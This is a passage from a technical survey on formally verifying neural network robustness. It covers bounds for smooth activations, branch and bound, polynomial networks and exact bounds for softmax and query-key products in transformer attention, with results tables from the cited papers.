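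For other networks, the bounds are tighter with ReLU than with tanh. The function $\tanh(x) + \tanh(-x)$ is always zero, but for $x$ between −2 and 2 the best pair of upper lines gives an upper bound of 0.40. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ on the same range, the lines give the true maximum of 2.

A verifier can choose the touching point by gradient ascent, as α,β-CROWN does with the slopes for ReLU. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives a formula for the tangent with a given slope, so the verifier only has to adjust the slope. An upper line with slope $a$ touches the sigmoid where the sigmoid equals $(1 + \sqrt{1 - 4a})/2$. In the paper's tests, this method gave slightly tighter bounds than α-CROWN in much less time. No relaxation that treats each sigmoid separately can be tighter than this one.

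Shi and colleagues extended adjustable bounding lines to sine and GELU. For GELU on a range containing zero, the upper line is the chord and the lower line can be any tangent between two limiting tangents, which the program finds by binary search. Sine also allows a family of tangents, but when the range contains several peaks and troughs, both lines are nearly flat and establish little more than that sine stays between −1 and 1.

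### Splitting a curve

Splitting the input range at zero eliminates the area between the lines for ReLU, which has a kink there, but only reduces it for tanh, which is curved. For inputs between −2 and 2, the split reduces the area from 4 to 0 for ReLU and from 1.59 to 1.12 for tanh. Splitting each half again at its midpoint reduces the tanh area to 0.25.

GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles general nonlinearities, takes its split points from Shi and colleagues' precomputed table. For each range, the table holds the point $p$ that minimizes the total area

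$$\int_l^p \bigl(\text{upper}_1(z) - \text{lower}_1(z)\bigr)\,dz + \int_p^u \bigl(\text{upper}_2(z) - \text{lower}_2(z)\bigr)\,dz,$$

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the lines for the left and right parts. The table covers ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, and where it has no valid point, the verifier splits in the middle.

Preparing the table took from 49 seconds for sigmoid to 112 seconds for sine, and the same table works for every image. The table takes up 4 megabytes for an activation with one input. For a product, which has two inputs and therefore four range limits, it takes up 800 megabytes even with steps of 0.1. The choice of split points affects speed but not soundness, because splitting at any point gives two valid subproblems.

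GenBaB also has to choose which neuron to split. Splitting a neuron's range changes only the bounding lines for the operations that use its value. GenBaB carries the output bound back through those operations to get an expression in the neuron's value. It then replaces that value with a linear bound saved during the first pass. This bound is in terms of the network's inputs, so GenBaB can skip the layers between the neuron and the inputs. An older rule, made for ReLU, discards the terms that depend on earlier neurons.

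### Results by activation

Shi and colleagues trained fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers on adversarial images. Before testing the verifier, they removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest. Each problem had a limit of 300 seconds on one graphics processor. The table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN proved without and with splitting, for networks of four layers with 100 neurons each:

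| Activation | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid | 28 → 58 | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| tanh | 25 → 49 | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| sine | 4 → 60 | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 44 → 82 | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

At the smallest radius, the sine network gained the most, rising from 4% to 60%. Both figures are shares of the hard images left after filtering, so they are not certified accuracies.

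The choice of which neuron to split mattered most for the sine network. With the older ReLU rule for choosing neurons and splits at the middle of each neuron's input range, the verifier proved 9 of the 100 problems. The new rule raised this to 56, and precomputed split points raised it to 60. For the GELU network, the corresponding numbers were 64, 74 and 82.

These gains were smaller on larger networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB proved 24 problems for sigmoid, 22 for sine and 39 for GELU. On a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of problems proved only from 6 to 10. On a small residual network with convolutional layers and GELU, it raised the number from 24 to 74.

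Splitting also helped little on some older sigmoid and tanh networks for handwritten digits. For a sigmoid network with nine layers, GenBaB proved 62 of 100 images robust, the same number as without splitting. Shi and colleagues suspect that the initial bounds were too loose because nobody had trained these networks for robustness. The published result for the verifier Marabou on the same network was 96 images proved robust, but an attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100, so at least four of those proofs must be false.

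LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step, multiply the outputs of sigmoids by other quantities that depend on the input. On one LSTM for digits, GenBaB proved 84 of 100 problems with splitting and 82 without. On two LSTMs for CIFAR-10, splitting raised the number proved from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14.

Small vision transformers showed much larger gains:

| Layers and attention heads | No splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting everything | Not refuted by attack |
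|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from splitting the ReLUs that these transformers also contain. Splitting the exponentials, products and divisions solved only one or two more problems per network. The results are therefore good evidence that branch and bound can help on a small transformer, but weak evidence that splitting the curved operations helps.

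### What bounded curvature offers

On narrow ranges, a smooth activation can be enclosed more tightly than a ReLU whose kink lies inside the range. If the activation's second derivative never exceeds $K$ in absolute value, two parallel lines with a vertical gap of at most $Kw^2/4$ can enclose it on any range of width $w$. Halving the range divides this bound by four. For tanh, $K$ is about 0.77, so on a range of width 0.1 the gap is at most 0.002. A ReLU whose kink lies in the middle of such a range has a gap of 0.025 at the kink. But most ReLUs are stable at small radii and have no gap, while every tanh neuron has a small one.

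Curvature can also certify a whole network at once. Suppose the margin $h$ never curves downward faster than $K$ in any direction, meaning that no eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives is below $-K$. Then for every input within Euclidean distance $\rho$ of $x_0$,

$$h(x) \ge h(x_0) - \rho\,\lVert \nabla h(x_0) \rVert - \tfrac12 K\rho^2,$$

where $\nabla h(x_0)$ is the gradient, the vector of slopes at $x_0$. The certified radius is the largest $\rho$ that keeps the right-hand side positive. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi developed certificates based on curvature bounds in 2020.

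The toy network with tanh shows the benefit of bounding curvature. The sign of $g$ decides the class. At $x_0 = (1, 0)$, $g$ is 1.523 and the nearest point of the other class is at distance 1. The network's Lipschitz constant is 2, which certifies a radius of $1.523/2 \approx 0.76$. The curvature formula certifies 0.96, because it uses the actual slope at $x_0$, which is only 0.84, and a bound $K$ of about 1.54 on how fast that slope can change. ReLU has no finite $K$, because its slope jumps at zero.

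It is hard to find a good curvature bound $K$ for a deep network. By the chain rule, the second derivative of the output is a sum with one term per layer. The term for layer $i$ includes the slopes of the layers up to $i$ twice and the slopes of later layers once. If each of $L$ layers can double distances, a bound on this term built from the sizes of the weight matrices grows like $4^i \cdot 2^{L-i}$. For the last layers, this is about $4^L$, the square of the Lipschitz bound $2^L$. The certified radius therefore soon becomes tiny as depth increases, unless training keeps the curvature small.

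### Comparing activations fairly

None of these results shows which activation is easiest to verify. A fair test would train the same architecture with each activation to similar accuracy, then run the same verifier on the same images with the same time limit. The four networks in Shi and colleagues' first table come closest, since they share an architecture, a dataset and a style of training. However, ReLU is not among them, and the filtering left a different set of images for each network, so GELU's 82 and tanh's 49 are shares of different sets. If CROWN already handles an activation well, the filtering also removes that network's easy images before the count.

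*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares ReLU and sigmoid versions of networks on three image datasets. It measures a related task, finding a set of input features that provably determines the network's answer, which requires many verification runs. The time limit for sigmoid networks was five times as long as for ReLU networks on handwritten digits and traffic signs, but both had the same limit, 1,000 seconds, on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the standard method did worse on sigmoid than on ReLU, while the paper's own method, which first verifies a simplified network, did about equally well on both.

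## Polynomial networks

The outputs of a polynomial network are polynomials in its inputs, so Tarski's original algorithm can decide whether the network meets any specification made of polynomial conditions, without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. The algorithm eliminates variables one at a time. For example, "some real $x$ satisfies $x^2 + bx + c = 0$" is true exactly when $b^2 - 4c \ge 0$, a condition that no longer contains $x$. Repeating this step reduces a statement about a whole network to a comparison of numbers.

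Decidability is a weak reason to prefer polynomial networks, because verification is also decidable for ReLU networks. The best general algorithms for finding a polynomial counterexample take time exponential in the number of variables. Polynomial networks also lack the short certificates that put the ReLU problem in NP. The only counterexample may be an irrational point such as $\sqrt{2}$, and each squaring layer can double the number of digits in a value, so thirty of them turn 2 into a number with more than a billion binary digits.

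A better reason is that algebra offers tools that ReLU networks cannot use directly, and on small examples these tools work very well.

### Squares and products in the toy network

With squaring as the activation, the toy network is

$$g(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2 = 2x_1^2 + 2x_2^2,$$

and its maximum on $[-1,1]^2$ is 4. Each hidden neuron has inputs between $-2$ and 2. The best upper line for squaring on that range is the chord, which is the constant 4, so linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 8, no better than interval arithmetic. The semidefinite relaxation has separate matrix entries for $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the box limits each of them to 1. Its bound is therefore $2 + 2 = 4$, the exact maximum.

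For a product $ab$, a linear verifier needs planes instead of lines. Garth McCormick described the standard ones in 1976. If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$, and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$, then $(u_a - a)(b - l_b)$ and $(a - l_a)(u_b - b)$ cannot be negative. Multiplying them out gives two upper planes:

$$ab \le u_a b + l_b a - u_a l_b, \qquad ab \le l_a b + u_b a - l_a u_b.$$

Two lower planes follow in the same way. The four planes form the smallest convex set that encloses the product over the whole range.

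In the bilinear variant of the toy network, $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, both between $-2$ and 2. The upper planes become $4 - 4x_2$ and $4 + 4x_2$. At $x_2 = 0$ both allow the product to be 4, which is again the interval bound. Splitting both factors at zero lowers the bound to 2. The true maximum is 1, because the product equals $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. The semidefinite relaxation gives this maximum without splitting, since the entry for $x_1^2$ is at most 1 and the entry for $x_2^2$ is at least 0.

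This exactness does not carry over to larger networks, because maximizing a quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, even for a network with one hidden layer of squaring neurons. Any graph can be encoded as such a network, with an input between $-1$ and 1 for each vertex and a neuron for each edge that squares the difference between the inputs at its two ends. The output is the sum of these squares, each weighted by ¼. It curves upward in every input, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box, where every input is $-1$ or 1. There the output counts the edges whose ends have opposite signs, and maximizing that count is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

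Neither relaxation is exact, even for a triangle. At most two of its three edges can have ends with opposite signs, so the true maximum is 2, but the linear relaxation gives 3 and the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.25.

### Counting the candidates for the nearest point

Verification is hard here because the box of allowed inputs has corners. If the allowed inputs form a Euclidean ball instead, a network with one squaring layer is easy to verify at any width, because the S-lemma makes the semidefinite relaxation exact. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar studied how fast this advantage disappears as the degree grows in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026).

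They treat certification as a distance problem. Let $h(x)$ be the margin between the correct class and one rival. The points where $h(x) = 0$ form an algebraic surface, and the network is robust within Euclidean distance $\rho$ of an image $x_0$ if the surface for every rival is farther away than $\rho$. At the nearest point of a smooth surface, the line back to $x_0$ meets the surface at a right angle. The nearest point therefore solves

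$$h(x) = 0, \qquad x - x_0 + \lambda \nabla h(x) = 0$$

for some number $\lambda$. With $n$ inputs, this is a system of $n + 1$ polynomial equations in $n + 1$ unknowns.

Other points solve the system too, such as the point on a circle farthest from $x_0$. The Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, is the number of solutions for a typical $x_0$, including those with complex coordinates. It is 2 for a circle, 3 for a parabola and 4 for an ellipse.

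For one hidden layer with activation $z^d$ and typical weights, Alexandr and colleagues proved that the ED degree is

$$d \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} (d-1)^i,$$

where $m$ is the smaller of the input dimension and the width of the hidden layer. For squaring, this is simply $2m$. A network with $s$ hidden layers has total degree $D = d^s$. If every hidden layer has at least $n$ neurons, the ED degree is

$$D \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (D-1)^i.$$

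They also proved a formula for networks with a bottleneck, where the first hidden layer has at least $n$ neurons and all later ones have a single neuron. The ED degree is then only $D \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (d-1)^i$. After the first layer, such a network has reduced the image to one number $t$, and the later layers can only set thresholds on $t$. Its decision boundary therefore consists of several level sets of the same simple function. A 28-by-28 image has 784 inputs, which gives these values:

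| Network on 784 inputs | Total degree | ED degree |
|---|---|---|
| One squaring layer, at least 784 neurons | 2 | 1,568 |
| Two squaring layers, the second with 1 neuron | 4 | 3,136 |
| One cubing layer, 10 neurons | 3 | 3,069 |
| One cubing layer, at least 784 neurons | 3 | about $3 \times 10^{236}$ |
| Two squaring layers, each with at least 784 neurons | 4 | $2(3^{784} - 1)$, about $2 \times 10^{374}$ |

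With one wide squaring layer, the system has 1,568 solutions and reduces to one polynomial equation in $\lambda$ of degree 1,568, which a computer can solve. A second such layer raises the number of solutions to about twice $3^{784}$, too many for any computer to list.

Networks between these extremes have intermediate ED degrees. A network with three inputs and two squaring layers, of three and two neurons, has an ED degree of 36, between the 12 given by the bottleneck formula and the 52 given by the wide formula. Atypical weights can lower the ED degree further. In a small experiment on the XOR problem, Alexandr and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the boundary toward a pair of crossing lines, which reduced the ED degree from 4 to 2.

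Verification may still be possible when a large ED degree rules out listing every candidate. Branch and bound, for instance, can discard a region without finding the candidates in it.

### Following solutions from an easy system to a hard one

To find all the candidates, Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation. The solver starts with an easy system whose solutions it knows and gradually deforms it into the system it has to solve, following each solution along the way. If $G$ is the easy system and $F$ the hard one, the intermediate systems are

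$$\gamma(1 - t)\,G + t\,F = 0, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is a random complex number that, with probability one, keeps the paths from colliding. For example, the solver can start from the three roots of $x^3 - 1 = 0$ and follow them to the roots of $x^3 - 4x^2 + 8x - 8 = 0$, which are 2 and $1 \pm \sqrt{3}\,i$. At each step it moves along the tangent of the path and then corrects the error with Newton's method. At the end it discards the complex solutions and measures the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest real one.

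Most solutions are complex. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, random weights and a fixed number $n$ of inputs, the expected number of real solutions grows no faster than $d^{n/2}$, while the total grows like $d^n$. With one input and an activation of degree 50, about 5 of the 50 solutions are real on average. The solver still has to follow every path, because it cannot determine in advance which ones will end at real points.

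The tests covered networks with 8 inputs, 6 or 10 hidden neurons per layer, and squaring or cubing as the activation. Alexandr and colleagues trained them to misclassify 80 planted points close to the test inputs, and the solver found a counterexample in all 80 cases. It took about 0.04 seconds per input for squaring and about 5 seconds for cubing. Alexandr and colleagues call the certificates exact, but the solver follows its paths in floating point. If it lost the path to the nearest point, it would report too large a radius. The 80 planted cases suggest that this is rare at such sizes but do not prove that it never happens.

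### Branch and bound for polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, verified much larger networks by computing bounds instead of listing candidates. Their networks have no activation functions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values elementwise by a linear function of the original input and adds the result to those values:

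$$x^{(k)} = (W_k^\top z) * x^{(k-1)} + x^{(k-1)},$$

where $z$ is the input. Every layer raises the degree by one, so eight layers give degree 8. Squaring layers double the degree each time and reach degree 8 after three.

Their verifier, VPN, needs a lower bound on the margin $h$ over a box with sides $[l_i, u_i]$. The margin may have many local minima, so gradient descent on $h$ itself could stop at the wrong one. VPN therefore adds a bowl-shaped function:

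$$\tilde h(z) = h(z) + \mu \sum_i (z_i - l_i)(z_i - u_i).$$

Inside the box, none of the added terms is positive, so $\tilde h$ never exceeds $h$. If $h$ never curves downward faster than $K$ in any direction, then $\mu = K/2$ makes $\tilde h$ convex. Gradient descent then approaches its global minimum, which is a lower bound for $h$. (Descent approaches the minimum from above, so a run that stops early gives a bound that is slightly too high. A strict proof would have to account for that error.)

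For the toy product $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, this method gives an upper bound of 2, compared with 4 for the McCormick planes. A variant with a separate $\mu$ for each input gives the exact maximum, 1. On a box of radius $\epsilon$ with $n$ inputs, $\tilde h$ lies at most $Kn\epsilon^2/2$ below $h$, so the bound is tighter for smaller boxes.

VPN bounds $K$ by applying interval arithmetic to the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix has about 764 million entries for the largest images tested, which are 96-by-96 color photographs from the STL-10 dataset. VPN never stores the matrix because it only needs to multiply it by vectors. During branch and bound, VPN halves the box along its widest side and runs an attack on each half to search for a counterexample.

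Abad Rocamora and colleagues first compared VPN with Gurobi, which can solve quadratic problems exactly. On a degree-2 network for CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1/255, both gave the same answer for all 460 correctly classified images, but VPN took 1 second per image and Gurobi took 250 seconds. On STL-10, Gurobi ran out of memory.

They then tested convolutional networks. In the table, all percentages are shares of the test images:

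| Dataset and degree | Accuracy | Radius | Withstood attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 98.6% | 0.026 | 94.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 63.5% | 1/255 | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 63.5% | 2/255 | 27.5% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 62.6% | 1/255 | 46.7% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, degree 4 | 62.6% | 2/255 | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| STL-10, degree 4 | 38.1% | 1/255 | 21.9% | 21.7% |

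The same branch-and-bound procedure certified no images when it used interval bounds on the output instead of the convex function. At small radii, VPN decided almost every image, but it took about 41 minutes per image on the STL-10 network. These networks are also fragile. At radius 2/255, more than half of the CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly have counterexamples.

VPN's main limit is the degree. Abad Rocamora and colleagues matched fully connected digit classifiers with ReLU networks of similar size and compared VPN's results with published ones for β-CROWN, the 2021 method that is now part of α,β-CROWN. Each pair in the table had the same radius:

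| Parameters | ReLU: certified / withstood attack | Polynomial degree | Polynomial: certified / withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 120,000 | 69.9% / 84.2% | 5 | 24.7% / 81.1% |
| about 320,000 | 77.4% / 90.1% | 5 | 88.0% / 91.1% |
| about 150,000 | 62.0% / 82.0% | 8 | 0.0% / 80.2% |
| about 440,000 | 73.5% / 91.1% | 8 | 0.6% / 91.6% |

The polynomial networks withstood attacks about as well as the ReLU networks, so the failures at degree 8 come from the verifier. Interval arithmetic overestimates the second derivatives a little more at every layer, until the bound on $K$ is useless. VPN also splits only the inputs, which is impractical for images.

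### Training polynomial activations

High degrees also make training unstable, because gradients can become very large or very small. Three cubing layers turn an input of 2 into $2^{27}$, about 134 million, and the slope at that input is about 1.8 billion. The same layers shrink an input of ½ to less than $10^{-8}$.

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *DeepBern-Nets*, avoid the problem by writing each activation in Bernstein form. For a neuron with inputs between $l$ and $u$, the activation is

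$$\sigma(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} c_k \binom{n}{k} \frac{(z - l)^k (u - z)^{n-k}}{(u - l)^n},$$

and training adjusts the coefficients $c_k$. The functions that multiply the coefficients are never negative on the range and always add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. The slope is at most $2n/(u - l)$ times the size of the largest coefficient. (The published bound leaves out the division by $u - l$, so it holds only for ranges at least one unit wide.) During training, the program computes $l$ and $u$ for every neuron by interval arithmetic, so each trained network comes with valid bounds for its whole input domain. This extra step adds between 20% and 500% to the training time.

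The verifier can use the same coefficients to bound the activation's output, which lies between the smallest and the largest of them. On $[-2, 2]$, squaring has the coefficients 4, −4 and 4, which give the range $[-4, 4]$, although a square is never negative. Splitting the input interval tightens this bound, and a short calculation gives the new coefficients. They are 4, 0, 0 on $[-2, 0]$ and 0, 0, 4 on $[0, 2]$, which give the exact range $[0, 4]$. For adversarially trained networks with activations of degree 2 to 6, Khedr and Shoukry report high certified accuracy with these bounds, while generic interval arithmetic certified no images. The comparison favors their method, because generic interval arithmetic is the weakest verifier in use.

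Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, extended the approach to classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Their program looks for regions of the input space in which every input produces a given output. They took a small box around each test image and searched it for inputs whose margin exceeds the box's median, which are about half of the inputs in the box. For one group of networks with 2.3 million parameters, the program certified regions covering 37% to 48% of those inputs in under three minutes per image. For a second group, it covered 2% to 6%. A baseline certified nothing in the same time using CROWN's linear bounds and splitting only the inputs.

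Polynomial networks appear to lose no accuracy compared with ReLU networks on handwritten digits. The fully connected polynomial networks that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained reached 96.2% to 97.5%, and the matching ReLU networks reached 94.7% to 97.2%. On CIFAR-10, their convolutional polynomial networks reached about 58%, five percentage points less than the ReLU networks, although the larger polynomial network had only a third as many parameters as its ReLU counterpart. All these CIFAR-10 accuracies are far below those of modern classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how polynomial networks would perform at the state of the art.

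A polynomial network can also imitate part of an existing model. Albool and Shoukry trained a Bernstein network to replace the last block and the classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model that they had tuned to judge whether a film review is positive. The substitute gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of the test sentences. They then proved that 6,320 of 6,321 single-word replacements in 43 sentences leave the substitute's answer unchanged. The original model's answer did not change for any of the 6,321, but the proofs cover only the substitute.

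### Networks that compute on encrypted data

Most recent work on polynomial activations is intended for homomorphic encryption rather than verification. Homomorphic encryption lets a server process data that it cannot read. The server can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but the comparisons in ReLU and max pooling take a lot of computation, as *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) explains. Designers therefore replace these operations with polynomials. They keep the degree low because each successive multiplication adds noise and computing time.

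Low-degree polynomials fit ReLU poorly because of its kink. *PRISM* (2025) reports a largest error of 0.331 for a degree-4 polynomial on inputs from −7 to 7, and recommends Softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, which is easier to approximate. Its degree-4 polynomial for Softplus is roughly

$$0.738 + 0.5z + 0.0887z^2 - 0.000685z^4.$$

Outside the fitted range, this polynomial quickly diverges from Softplus. At $z = 20$, Softplus is almost exactly 20, while the polynomial is about −63. An unusual input could therefore make the network's answer badly wrong, and the server would not detect the error because it handles only encrypted values. Bound propagation could rule this out in advance by proving that no allowed input drives any neuron outside its fitted range.

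A polynomial activation does not always need to fit ReLU closely. *Volley Revolver* (2025) starts with a cubic approximation of ReLU in a digit classifier, then adjusts each layer's coefficients during training. The quadratic replacement method chooses polynomials that may differ considerably from ReLU but leave the network's final answers unchanged on a chosen set of examples. Testing those examples does not prove that the answers stay the same for other inputs.

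How much accuracy a polynomial network loses depends on its architecture and task. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) describes a program that selects polynomials separately for each model and dataset. Vision transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks, which lost more as the tasks became harder. In these encrypted systems, the polynomial network is the one that runs, so a verification certificate for it applies directly to the deployed system, apart from the noise that encryption adds.

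## Transformer attention: softmax and the query-key product

Products of two varying quantities, which some polynomial networks use in place of activation functions, also occur in every attention layer of a transformer, alongside exponentials and divisions. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or image patches, and stores each token as a vector. An attention head lets one token gather information from the others. To update token $i$, the head computes a query $q = W_Q x_i$ from it, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ from every token $j$. It then computes

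$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query. The score $s_j$ determines how much attention token $j$ receives, and the output $y$ is an average of the values with the attention weights $a_j$.

The queries, keys and values are linear in the tokens, but the three steps in the formula are not. Each score is a sum of $d$ products in which both factors can change with the input. Softmax then makes every weight depend on every score. The head multiplies these weights by values that can also change with the input.

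Most transformers also use layer normalization, which shifts the entries of each token's vector to have mean zero and divides them by their standard deviation. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers contain ordinary activations such as ReLU or GELU.

### The first transformer verifiers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) brought linear bound propagation to transformers. It bounds each product above by one McCormick plane and below by another, encloses the exponential between two lines, and treats a division $x/y$ as the product of $x$ and $1/y$.

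Substituting backward through attention takes a lot of computation, because the verifier has to track how every position depends on every other. Shi and colleagues instead computed the bounds of each attention layer in a forward pass, directly in terms of the perturbed words, and substituted backward only through the other layers. On small test models, this reduced the time from about 140 seconds to 26, and the bounds were almost as tight.

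They tested transformers that judge whether a review is positive. The vector of one word could move anywhere within a Euclidean ball. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the closest word that would change the answer. These are averages over ten Yelp reviews:

| Layers | Radius certified by interval bounds | Radius certified by linear bounds | Distance to the nearest word that changes the answer |
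|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

A vector that lies between real words might change the answer at a smaller distance, so the last column is only an upper limit on the true radius. But this limit barely changes with depth, while the certified radius falls by a factor of almost seven, which suggests that most of the decrease comes from the bounds. Shi and colleagues considered large pretrained models such as BERT too difficult to verify tightly at the time.

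A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, used zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a fixed number plus multiples of unknowns shared with other values, so $x$ and $-x$ still cancel when the verifier adds them. Their tool, DeepT, certified radii on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. It also certified long texts against every combination of synonym substitutions, which would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long to check one by one.

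### An exact bound for softmax

Later work looked for tighter bounds on softmax itself. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) treats softmax as a single operation, and its bounds certified more images and sentences than earlier linear bounds did. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax attention and solve one part of the problem exactly.

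Suppose the verifier has already found a range for each score, and the rest of the network turns the attention weights $a_j$ into a margin $\sum_j c_j a_j$ with known coefficients $c_j$. The verifier must then find the smallest possible margin when each score can take any value in its range, independently of the others.

Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 4, and let each exponential $y_j = e^{s_j}$ lie between 1 and 2. The margin is

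$$\frac{0 \cdot y_1 + 1 \cdot y_2 + 4 \cdot y_3}{y_1 + y_2 + y_3}.$$

If only one $y_j$ varies, this fraction either never decreases or never increases as $y_j$ grows, so it reaches its minimum at one end of that variable's range. The minimum over the whole box is therefore reached at a corner. With $K$ tokens the box has $2^K$ corners, so three tokens give 8.

Sorting removes most of them. The margin is a weighted average of the coefficients, and raising $y_j$ pulls it toward $c_j$. At the minimum, every token whose coefficient is below the average must therefore be at the upper end of its range, and every token whose coefficient is above it must be at the lower end. Once the coefficients are in increasing order, the only question is where to switch from upper ends to lower ends, which leaves $K + 1$ candidates:

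| $y_1, y_2, y_3$ | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6/5 = 1.20 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |

The exact minimum margin is 1.2. Bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for each, and so a lower bound of only $0.2 + 4 \cdot 0.2 = 1.0$ on the margin. Requiring the weights to sum to one raises this bound to 1.1. No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can prove a lower bound above 1.2, because some scores within those ranges produce that margin.

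Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this solver into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small models that cut a handwritten digit into patches and apply attention to them. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images that each method certified:

| Task | Radius | CROWN | With exact softmax bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
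| 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| all ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| all ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gains for two digits are large, but with all ten digits the verifier still fails on most images. On synthetic attention problems, it certified 18% of those with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. The average margin under the strongest attack also falls, from 0.25 at four tokens to 0.07 at 32, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof.

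The remaining looseness comes from treating the scores as independent. They all depend on the same query, so they cannot all reach their worst values at once. A token's value also changes together with its score, which the ranges alone do not capture.

### Why the query-key product makes the problem hard

Solving the softmax problem exactly takes little more time than sorting a list. Ataei proves that computing the scores' true effect is much harder because it involves multiplying a varying query by varying keys.

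Two tokens are enough for the proof. The query token contains a vector $x$ and the other token a vector $y$, with every entry between $-1$ and 1. The query token's score for itself is fixed at 0, and its score for the other token is $s = x^\top Q y$ for some matrix $Q$. The values are fixed at 0 for the query token and 1 for the other. The head's output is then

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + 1},$$

which increases with $s$. Finding the largest output therefore means finding the largest $x^\top Q y$. The maximum cut problem can be written in this form, so certifying even one such head is NP-hard.

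The bilinear form $s = x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 - x_2y_2$ from the discussion of semidefinite relaxations shows where the error arises:

| Treatment of the products | Largest score | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| exact | 2 | 0.881 |
| semidefinite relaxation | 2.83 | 0.944 |
| linear relaxation | 4 | 0.982 |

All three rows compute softmax exactly, so the whole error comes from the products.

Ataei shows that approximating the largest output is also hard. For heads of this kind whose score can vary over an interval of length 1.12 to 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always bound the largest output to within 1/200 of the output's range unless P = NP.

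The problem becomes easy if the query token cannot change. Each score is then a linear function of one other token. Let $h_j$ be the part of token $j$'s value that matters for the specification. The output can exceed a threshold $\lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda)$$

can be positive. Each term now depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximize the terms separately and adjust $\lambda$ until the total is zero. (At the minimum of 1.2 in the three-token example, the corresponding sum is $-2.4 - 0.4 + 2.8 = 0$.) Ataei computed exact worst cases this way for every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, in a median of 0.13 seconds each.

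The same method handles word substitutions even when the query varies, as long as each position has a list of allowed words. The verifier solves a fixed-query problem for each candidate query word. With 20 positions and ten candidates for each, it solves ten problems instead of checking $10^{20}$ sentences. The result is exact only for a single head applied directly to the words, because after one attention layer every token depends on all the words it attended to.

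### Certificates that link scores to values

For queries that vary continuously, Ataei uses a semidefinite relaxation. Its matrix includes products of query changes and key changes, and products of attention weights and token changes. The second group links the attention a token receives to the value the head reads from it. If moving a token in some direction raises its score but lowers its value, a method that bounds scores and values separately will combine the highest score with the highest value, although no input produces both.

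The relaxation must also represent softmax. If $t_j$ is the logarithm of the weight $a_j$, then $a_j = e^{t_j}$. An exponential cone, a type of convex constraint that standard solvers support, enforces $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly. The chord of the exponential gives an upper bound on $a_j$.

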